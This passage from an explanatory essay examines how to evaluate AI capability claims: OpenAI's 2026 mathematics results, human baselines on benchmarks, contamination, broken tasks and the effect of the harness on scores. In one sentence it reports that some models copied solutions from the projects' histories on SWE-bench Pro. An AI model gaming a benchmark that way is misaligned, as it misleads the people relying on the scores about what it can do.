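2. The harness must stay fixed, including the prompts, the tools and the number of tries, because a better harness can nearly double the same model's score, as it did on SWE-bench Verified.
3. The tester must count every attempt, including crashes and runs that someone stopped early.
4. The outputs must be public, so that others can look for errors and for wrong answers that the scorer accepted.
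5. Outsiders must be able to use the same version of the model. This is how LMArena found the difference between the two versions of Maverick.
6. Someone independent of the developer must do the scoring, under rules set in advance.

It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a test is independent. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* notes that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a supposedly independent mathematics benchmark, and that this became known only after OpenAI had announced a record score on it. Readers should have known about the funding when they judged the score, though the funding doesn't make the score wrong.

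Estimating a model's success rate requires counting every attempt. If outsiders choose 20 tasks and a model completes 8 of them at the first try, its success rate on such tasks is about 40%, with a wide 95% interval of 19% to 64%. A video of the best of those eight successes would give no estimate. Ten successes in ten unselected attempts make a success rate below 74% unlikely, because a system with a 74% success rate would succeed ten times in a row only 5% of the time.

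### When outsiders can't use the model

Developers often announce results from models that nobody else can use. Some of these claims are still easy to check from the output alone. If a company claims that its model found the factors of a huge number, anyone can multiply them. Failed attempts don't affect whether the factors are correct, but people need to know how many there were to estimate how often the model would succeed or what an answer would cost.

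In July 2025 OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had three former medallists grade the proofs. Gary Marcus called the achievement impressive but asked how much each problem cost and how the model differed from earlier ones, which can't be determined from a correct proof.

Outsiders can also set the tasks. In the First Proof challenge, leading specialists posed ten research problems from their own fields and asked for complete proofs. OpenAI reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had run an internal model on all ten, and it published the attempts. Ten problems are too few for a precise success rate, but OpenAI did not choose them and could not quietly drop the ones it failed.

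To support a claim about reliability, a company can let an independent evaluator test the model under a confidentiality agreement, watch the runs and publish how many succeed. It can also invite others to repeat the test when the model comes out. Repeating the test is useful even if the first one was honest, because the released model may differ from the one tested. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of puzzle benchmarks, found that the released version of OpenAI's o3 did worse than the preview it had tested earlier. If a company offers neither a checkable output nor an outside test, readers have no evidence beyond the company's own statement.

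### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's mathematics announcements of 2026 are a good test of these criteria, because nobody outside the company could use the model behind the main ones. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time.

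The Clay Institute's official version of the problem contains four statements, and proving any one of them settles it. In statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force on it always stays smooth. In C and D, some smooth flow breaks down, and a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI claimed C and D. Its solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches while it speeds up, under a force that stays smooth. This resolves the problem as the institute stated it, but doesn't settle whether a fluid with no outside force can break down, which is what many people would take "the equations break down" to mean.

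OpenAI published a 166-page proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The order of events did not help the company's credibility. According to The Next Web, OpenAI described the result on a press call before it had published the proof. By then the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and his collaborator Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had posted their own results on related equations with Lean files that anyone could check.

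Once OpenAI released its files, anyone with a suitable computer could check the central claim without the model. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University confirmed that the Lean code compiled and described a consensus among mathematicians that the proof is correct. Few people could afford to repeat the search for the proof, which NPR estimated cost $6 million to $10 million, based on OpenAI's public prices and the roughly 130 billion tokens the agents produced.

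A computer can confirm that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person still has to confirm that this is the statement everyone cares about. Bailey and Polu (2022) discussed a theorem that OpenAI had published as an example of its system's work. Bailey had noticed an f where there should have been a g. Polu, who had worked on the system, agreed that the mistake made the theorem much easier, although the proof was valid for the theorem as written. Mathematicians checking the Navier–Stokes result therefore need to read the definitions and the final statement closely and make sure that the code doesn't assume anything extra, which is far less work than reading 166 pages.

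International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* pointed out that the Clay Institute had not accepted the proof as of September. This is hardly evidence against the proof, because the institute's rules require publication and then a two-year wait before it awards a prize. OpenAI has also said it won't claim the money.

The announcement contained more than one claim, and the evidence for each is different.

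| Claim | What outsiders can check | Standing in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem is true | The proof and the Lean code | Widely accepted |
| About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours | Nothing beyond OpenAI's account | Plausible but unverified |
| OpenAI did not use the rival pair's work | Similarities between the proofs, and timing | Disputed |
| The model can do this for other hard problems | The results released in October | Partly supported |

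OpenAI's account also shows how much people did. Staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. After one group solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents off the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass the most useful ideas between groups, and switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through. All this was legitimate and OpenAI disclosed it, but it means the result did not come from typing the problem into a fixed harness and waiting 88 hours.

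OpenAI had planned to try every open Millennium Prize problem and reported solving one. That gives readers a rough idea of the failures, which company announcements often omit. Earlier in the year, after OpenAI solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős, the Oxford mathematician Ursula Martin complained in an interview, "We are not told about the model's failures" (quoted in New Savanna, 2026).

### The dispute over credit

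OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It later realised the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had been using AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI to extend the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had spent years constructing fluid breakdowns with the help of an outside force.

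Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reported that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied the rumours about the proof's origins. Bubeck said the company's model had solved the Euler problem by entirely different means, but the Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI maintains that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It says it's unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

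Buckmaster at first stressed that he was not claiming OpenAI had used the pair's drafts, as Point.md's *Cei mai importanți matematicieni din lume au declarat că IA reprezintă o* reported. Two weeks later he told NPR he believed someone had tipped the company off about their approach, though he said the agents could have been the source and called his evidence circumstantial. Outsiders can't settle this without OpenAI's internal records.

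The outcome affects what the theorem shows about the model, though not whether the theorem is true. Choosing a promising approach is a large part of solving a hard problem, so a system that found the approach unaided has done more than one that received it from people, directly or indirectly.

A similar argument had broken out in August over ten results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI presented them in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean certificate for each, and said the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. One, on how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of a thousand or more dimensions, relied on an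 argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator. Miller considered this effectively plagiarism. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and it corrected its description of the problems.

The critics objected to the claim of novelty, which Lean can't check. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noticed another gap on the day he read the announcement. OpenAI had given a cost of about $2,000 for the solutions but hadn't said how many problems it had spent money on without solving.

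### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's next large release partly addressed that objection. In September the company had claimed that its internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but had not named them. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, after giving the model about 4,000 problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, these were the results the company judged significant enough to publish.

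The model's success rate is not simply 372 divided by 4,000 (about 9%), because OpenAI may have left out correct but minor results, one problem may have led to several families, and some of the published proofs may be wrong. Still, knowing that the 372 families came from 4,000 problems is much more informative than not knowing the number of problems.

The procedure was also closer to a fixed test than the Navier–Stokes effort was. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all the results. On average, each took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two exceptions. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, which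 is central to the study of prime numbers, and the other is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem. These two are among the results most likely to make headlines, but they are not examples of what the model does in three hours.

*An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof shortly after the release. If each family has one main result, about 156 had a Lean proof and 216 didn't. If each of those 216 had a 5% chance of containing a serious error (an invented figure), about 11 would be wrong, and the chance that all were right would be practically zero. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss the whole release because several proofs were bad, or to accept the rest because a few were verified.

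Readers found a sign error in a proof almost at once, and on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of it, leaving 719. It also revised fourteen others. Such quick corrections are a reason to publish everything openly, but they also show why the number of manuscripts shouldn't be taken as the number of discoveries.

The release includes claimed proofs of some well-known statements, such as the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Mathematicians had not confirmed these claims when the news reports appeared. Anyone can check the public repository to see whether a given result has a Lean proof and whether OpenAI has since revised it.

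An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI set up in September had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* adds that the group had asked them not to turn breakthroughs into marketing exercises. OpenAI released the computing power, the number of problems and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families. It did not disclose the prompts or the model's name, and the group had not endorsed the findings. Other researchers can therefore check many of the proofs but can't repeat the test that produced them.

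Meta had announced a much smaller set of results a few days earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), Meta said its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians solve five open problems through the ordinary chat window. The mathematicians did part of the work, but other people can put the same questions to the same product.

### What the mathematicians objected to

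On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a joint letter about the race to solve famous problems. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) quotes their view that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned". They see solving a problem as a means to understanding, which takes time. They also complained that companies often announce solutions in haste, without explaining the new ideas or citing earlier work. The letter did not dispute the proof. James Maynard, one of the signatories, told NPR that mathematicians had found it very difficult to extract any understanding from the proof, though few of them believe it is wrong.

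In its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the European Mathematical Society called the announcement a milestone in the history of mathematics. It also drew attention to the paper's acknowledgement that mathematicians and AI models had produced the result together.

Another joint statement gives general advice about AI claims, but it is easy to mistake for a verdict on the Navier–Stokes proof. In late September a column in MIT Technology Review advised policymakers to be sceptical of AI companies' claims. According to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), the column cited hundreds of mathematicians who had warned that the industry has a commercial incentive to exaggerate. Their warning closely matches a passage in Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues' (2026) *Leiden Declaration on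 Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorses and more than 2,600 people have signed. Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", the declaration advises governments to consult experts instead of relying on press releases.

The declaration is dated 2 June, three months before the Navier–Stokes announcement, so its warning could not have been about that proof. Anyone who took the warning as a reason to think the theorem false would probably have been wrong. The declaration also advised asking mathematicians, who would have said that the proof was probably correct, badly written and closely related to other people's work.

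Alper and colleagues also object to companies using particular mathematical tasks as a measure of general reasoning. Computers can check formal proofs automatically, which gives AI developers almost unlimited feedback for training. A model trained that way may improve much faster at proofs than at work where answers are harder to check, such as planning a company's budget or treating a patient.

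## What does a superhuman benchmark score show?

Chess programs that beat every human player can fairly be called "superhuman", but claims about language models rarely meet that standard. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a "superhuman" benchmark result means a score above the average human accuracy on the benchmark's questions. A model can beat that average and still score lower than many of the people who took the test.

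A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test as the model. To interpret one, a reader needs to know who the people were, how many took part, what they stood to gain by doing well, and how much time and which tools they had. The reader also needs to know how their answers were turned into a single number, because that rule alone can determine whether a model counts as better than people.

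### One score, above and below human level

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025) tried out candidate puzzles on 407 people from many professions. They paid each person $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle solved.

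The foundation has put the average test-taker at 60%. The paper gives other averages, which depend on how one counts. People solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, but 75% of attempts succeeded when the researchers grouped the results by puzzle. At least two people solved every puzzle in the final test sets, so the foundation can also say that humans solve 100%. An AI system that scored 70% would compare with these figures as follows:

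| Human figure | Value | A system at 70% is |
|---|---|---|
| Average test-taker | 60% | above human level |
| Test grids solved, out of all attempts | 66% | above human level |
| Successful attempts, grouped by puzzle | 75% | below human level |
| Puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% | below human level |

A company and a critic could both cite accurate figures from the same experiment, the company to announce that its system beats humans at abstract reasoning, and the critic to reply that it fails three in ten puzzles that ordinary people can solve.

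The 100% comes from the researchers' rule of discarding any puzzle that fewer than two people solved. Suppose only 30% of the public can solve a certain puzzle, and ten people try it. The chance that at least two of them succeed is about 85%, so a puzzle that most people can't solve will usually be kept. *ARCANA* (2026), a similar benchmark of 200 analogy puzzles, kept puzzles that almost everyone failed. One depends on Kepler's second law, which only one of its six participants knew. People averaged 69% on ARCANA, and 96% of its puzzles were solved by at least two people.

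The human baseline for the hidden puzzles of the first ARC benchmark came from two people, who scored 97% and 98%. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88%, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues write that this surpassed the "nominal human baseline" for the first time, although both people had scored higher.

Low scores on these benchmarks have not lasted long. In May 2025, the best system in the paper's table scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, above all the human averages in the table but still below the 100%.

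### Reading comprehension in 2018

The 2018 headlines about machines that read better than people were based on results from SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Its main score is the percentage of answers that exactly match a phrase marked in the text. Humans scored 82.3%, Alibaba's system 82.4% and Microsoft's 82.7%. SQuAD also has an official score that gives partial credit for overlapping words. Humans scored 91.2% on it and both systems scored below 89%, so the companies could claim a win only on the stricter measure.

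The human figure was also lower than careful readers would have achieved. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, a 2023 paper on natural language understanding by Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, traced how researchers had produced it. Crowdworkers earned $9 an hour and were told to answer five questions in two minutes. The researchers treated one worker's answer as the human answer and compared it with what the other workers had marked. The baseline therefore partly measured how often hurried people choose exactly the same words, since a worker who marked "in 1997" where the others had marked "1997" would have got the question wrong.

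Declerck and colleagues found similar problems in SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks. The best systems beat the human baseline on six of them, but most of the human scores came from 100 questions per task, while the systems answered the full test. On a task of yes-or-no questions about a passage, people scored 89.0% and the best system in the comparison scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the human score runs from about 81% to 94%, so the system's lead could be due to chance. On another task, the workers who provided the human answers earned only $3.60 an hour.

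Some of the official answers were wrong. One question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The official answer is yes, but the accompanying passage says shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo. Anyone who reads the passage correctly loses a point, while a model trained on thousands of similar examples may have learned the habits of the people who wrote the answers.

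Declerck and colleagues concluded that nobody had real evidence that language models were superhuman, and that nobody could claim the opposite either without experiments run under fair conditions. Their scepticism about the 2018 claim was justified, but it would have been a poor basis for predicting the next few years. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 169 out of 170 on the verbal part of the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Many of the verbal questions require inference, which SQuAD hardly tested.

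### Translation "parity"

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Raters had compared the translations and found no significant difference. Two groups of researchers soon retested the claim.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, noticed that part of the Chinese test material had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and so easier to translate back. When they used only articles originally written in Chinese, they found evidence that the system had not reached parity. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and were better at telling human from machine translations.

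For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), professional translators with nearly 14 years of experience on average compared human and machine translations of single sentences and whole articles. Their preference for the human translation was stronger when they judged whole articles. A system that translates one sentence at a time may, for example, give the same person two different names, and a rater notices the mistake only when reading the sentences together.

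*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) attributes the parity finding to weaknesses in the evaluation's design. Professional translators significantly preferred the human translations, but non-experts did not. Raters who can't tell good translations from mediocre ones will find parity between almost any two translators, so the value of a "no significant difference" result depends on the raters' skill. The paper acknowledges that hiring professionals to read full documents is expensive, which is one reason weaker tests are common.

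Later systems did much better, and by 2024 general-purpose language models were among the strongest entrants in WMT, the main annual machine translation contest. Its organisers still called their report "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet".

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test-takers". Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* also gave the 90th percentile and noted that the test had included the essays, which many people had expected to be too hard for AI. According to Tech Brew (2024), the score of 297 was enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam.

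A percentile depends on who else is in the group. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, pointed out that the 90th percentile came close to figures for people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them had failed in July and were trying again, and they score well below test-takers in general. Martínez estimated the percentile for other groups, using the same score of 297:

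| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | – |
| July test-takers | 68th or 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected this conclusion. Martínez had to make statistical assumptions for some of the groups, so the lower rows are rougher estimates. But the choice of comparison group clearly matters a lot. For a client deciding whether to trust GPT-4 in place of a lawyer, the relevant group is people who passed, and GPT-4's essays were far below their average.

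The recalculation changed GPT-4's rank, but it had still passed. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored around the 10th percentile by the original method, so even the lower estimates for GPT-4 imply a large improvement. The essays soon improved too. In 2025, professors at the University of Maryland's law school gave OpenAI's o3 marks from B to A+ for its answers to eight of their final exams.

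These three famous cases, like the staged demonstrations, can't provide a base rate. In each case, the announcement went beyond the evidence, and later systems came much closer to justifying it.

### Reporting the people as carefully as the model

Many benchmark papers don't measure human performance. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found a human baseline in 146 of the benchmark papers it reviewed and no baseline in 305. When a paper does include a baseline, readers often can't judge it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons, asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also asks for the testing conditions and any differences between the human test and the AI test. If developers have no human baseline, it asks them to explain why.

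*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard and found that all three included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently.

Even with better reporting, whether a score counts as superhuman depends on which people were tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. This would be a sensible baseline for everyday reasoning. But on a research-level mathematics test, most of these people would score zero, so a model that scored 2% would be "superhuman".

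For mathematics, Epoch AI tested much stronger people. Its FrontierMath benchmark contains difficult original problems, from undergraduate to research level. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT between eight teams, made up of about forty gifted students and specialists. The teams had four and a half hours to work on 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code but not use generative AI, and the winning team received $1,000.

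OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22% of the problems, more than the average team (19%) but fewer than the best team (26%). All eight teams together solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. This combined score favours the humans, because the teams had up to eight tries at each problem and the model had only one. Time may have favoured the model, which needed 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants reported in a survey afterwards that they had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem.

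Epoch AI also tried to estimate how well people would do on the whole benchmark, which has a different mix of difficulty. Adjusting for this raised the average team's score to about 30%, but it also put o4-mini at 37%, when its real score on the whole benchmark was 19%, so Epoch doubted the method. Readers could follow this reasoning only because Epoch had published the conditions and results in detail.

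### Answers the model has already seen

Researchers call it contamination when a benchmark's questions and answers end up in a model's training data. Declerck and colleagues cite a question-answering system whose accuracy fell from 76% to below 2% on questions where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025), a survey of reasoning tests, observes that when models reach human level on a benchmark, it is generally unclear whether ability or contamination is the main cause.

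SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to memorization because its bug reports and the original human fixes both come from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an experiment in which one model prompted three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or exact details of the tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix when given only the task's identification number.

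This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. One clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Those tasks account for about 6 percentage points of its score on the 500-task benchmark. In one of them, the hidden tests require a setting called "edit_only" that the bug report doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had added it.

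### Questions with wrong answers

Those 31 tasks were nearly impossible because the tests were faulty. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 tasks that o3 often failed, and they found serious problems in 59.4%. Some tests required details the description never mentioned, such as a specific function name. Others checked for features nobody had asked for. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the task description covered only one of them, but the tests checked for all three.

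That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If the rest were sound, a model could score at most about 84% without memorised answers or lucky guesses. The researchers' forecast of 87% for January 2026 was therefore hardly achievable without one or the other. Scores levelled off at around 81%, perhaps because the models were running out of sound tasks rather than because progress in coding was slowing.

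OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later in 2026 audited that too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

If no model could pass a broken task, the best possible score would be about 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. OpenAI's automated review found such tests in 4.1% of all tasks, and its human reviewers found them in 9.4%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Since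 flawed tasks can make a model look either worse or better than it is, a reader can't correct the total score without checking each task.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's newest benchmark, consists of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, as well as on how far the player gets. In September 2026 the foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, one from each of two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different settings of how much the model reasons before it acts:

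| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI built these features for its own products.

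OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher figure, but the official harness made the model work out the game again after every action, which no human tester had to do.

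ARC Prize now reports both results. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it. People can remember their own reasoning, so the Provider Adapter arguably allows a fairer comparison with them. In another experiment, Astra could write and run its own programs. ARC Prize warned against comparing that result with its human testing, because the human testers had no such tools.

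News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses and admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Astra's score is still eight times Sol's, so the headline is only partly right. Sol also reached just 38.3% with settings much like the adapter's, though on a different set of games.

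The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 came from about 500 members of the public. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which is a harder standard than the average player because it leaves out people who got stuck. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. If that is about right for the hidden games too, Astra beat the average person even with the Standard harness.

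On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The foundation is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real-world problems.

### When a score is too low

Correcting errors in FrontierMath raised scores, though most writing about benchmark errors warns that scores are inflated. Epoch AI first estimated, from a second review of some of the problems, that about 1 in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch eventually corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

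Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that after problems in FrontierMath were corrected, scores went up for models across the board, while their ranking stayed similar. Models had been losing points for correct answers. In October 2025, Epoch had argued that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time. Part of the rest was probably out of reach because the official answers were wrong, so a reader who treated those failures as a limit of AI would have been misled.

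Because OpenAI funded FrontierMath, it can see most of the 300 problems it commissioned and their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. This access is a good reason to be careful with OpenAI's scores, but it can't explain a competitor's result. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected benchmark in June 2026, with 87% on the three lower tiers and 88% on the hardest.

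Gains on many separate tests are harder to explain away than a gain on one, because leaked answers or lax standards on one benchmark don't help a model on a different one. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. According to its *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Astra didn't lead in every area, since Fable 5.1 beat it on software engineering by 167 to 164.

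The tests are not completely independent, because many draw on the same public websites and developers train models on tasks that resemble popular benchmarks. Problems that did not exist when a model was trained are therefore especially useful. One example is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones, according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). Open research problems are an even stronger safeguard, because nobody has an answer that could leak.

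The same article describes a test in which Epoch's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked AI systems which step of the manual first used each part. The top models got about 40% right. Epoch's informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. AI systems can make real progress on mathematics and coding and still fail at tasks like this one, and a high score on one kind of test is weak evidence of how they would do on the other.

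### Wording that a score supports

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab compares models with human experts and keeps its claims suitably narrow. When it says a model has reached expert level, it means only that the model matched or exceeded the experts' accuracy on "these specific, closed-ended sets of benchmark tasks". The lab also discloses that the experts had limited time.

An accurate report of a score names the exact model and harness, the version of the benchmark, and the human group with its conditions. If a competing baseline would reverse the verdict, it belongs in the same sentence. Rewritten this way, the announcements would have been less exciting:

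| Claim | What the evidence supported |
|---|---|
| AI reads better than people (2018) | Two systems matched the marked phrase slightly more often than hurried crowdworkers did, when the answer was in the text |
| AI translates as well as professionals (2018) | Raters who saw single sentences did not significantly prefer the human translations |
| GPT-4 is in the top 10% on the bar exam (2023) | GPT-4 scored 297, a pass everywhere, and ranked near the 68th percentile of July test-takers |
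| Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Astra scored 99.9% with its developer's memory features and 62.7% with the harness common to all models |

These sentences don't mention reading, translation or legal work in general, because whether a score carries over to useful work is a separate question. To be called "superhuman" without qualification, a model would have to beat the best available people on new problems, with equal access to tools and enough time for the people to do their best. An honest headline for the imagined system that scores 70% on ARC-AGI-2 would be "AI solves 70% of puzzles; average person solves 60%, but at least two people have solved each puzzle."

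## What does the claimant gain from being believed?

Microsoft and OpenAI both had products to sell when they announced that their systems had matched human professionals. Almost everyone who makes a bold claim about AI gains something if others believe it, so most published checklists tell readers to consider the speaker's motives. They explain less about how, and how much, a motive distorts a claim.

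A motive can distort a claim without anyone lying. A company that runs twenty tests can publish the twelve on which its model did best. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a tester who finished a 680,000-line code migration in less than a day. It also reports that the model succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts to cut a web app's loading times. The second result gives a success rate. The migration is one story from an unknown number of testers, and companies don't put disappointing stories on a launch page, so it doesn't show how often testers got results like that.

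Wording matters most when a result is close to a threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Both "less than two" and "roughly two" describe that figure accurately, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

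Interests also affect who works at AI companies and whose views the media report. People who think AI is a dead end seldom apply to AI companies. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of its responsible practices. If its staff agree that AI will be both powerful and dangerous, this is partly because people with those views applied. The linguist Emily Bender complains in *Prospect* that the news media accept whatever industry insiders tell them and ignore critics or relegate them to a "sceptics box".

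### How large the bias is in medicine and finance

Medicine has some of the best data on this. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the published trials of twelve antidepressants with all the trials the companies had registered with the FDA, the American drug regulator. The FDA considered 38 of the 74 registered trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared, 3 appeared as failures, and 11 appeared in a form that suggested success. A doctor who read the journals would have seen 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94%, while the FDA's figure was 51%.

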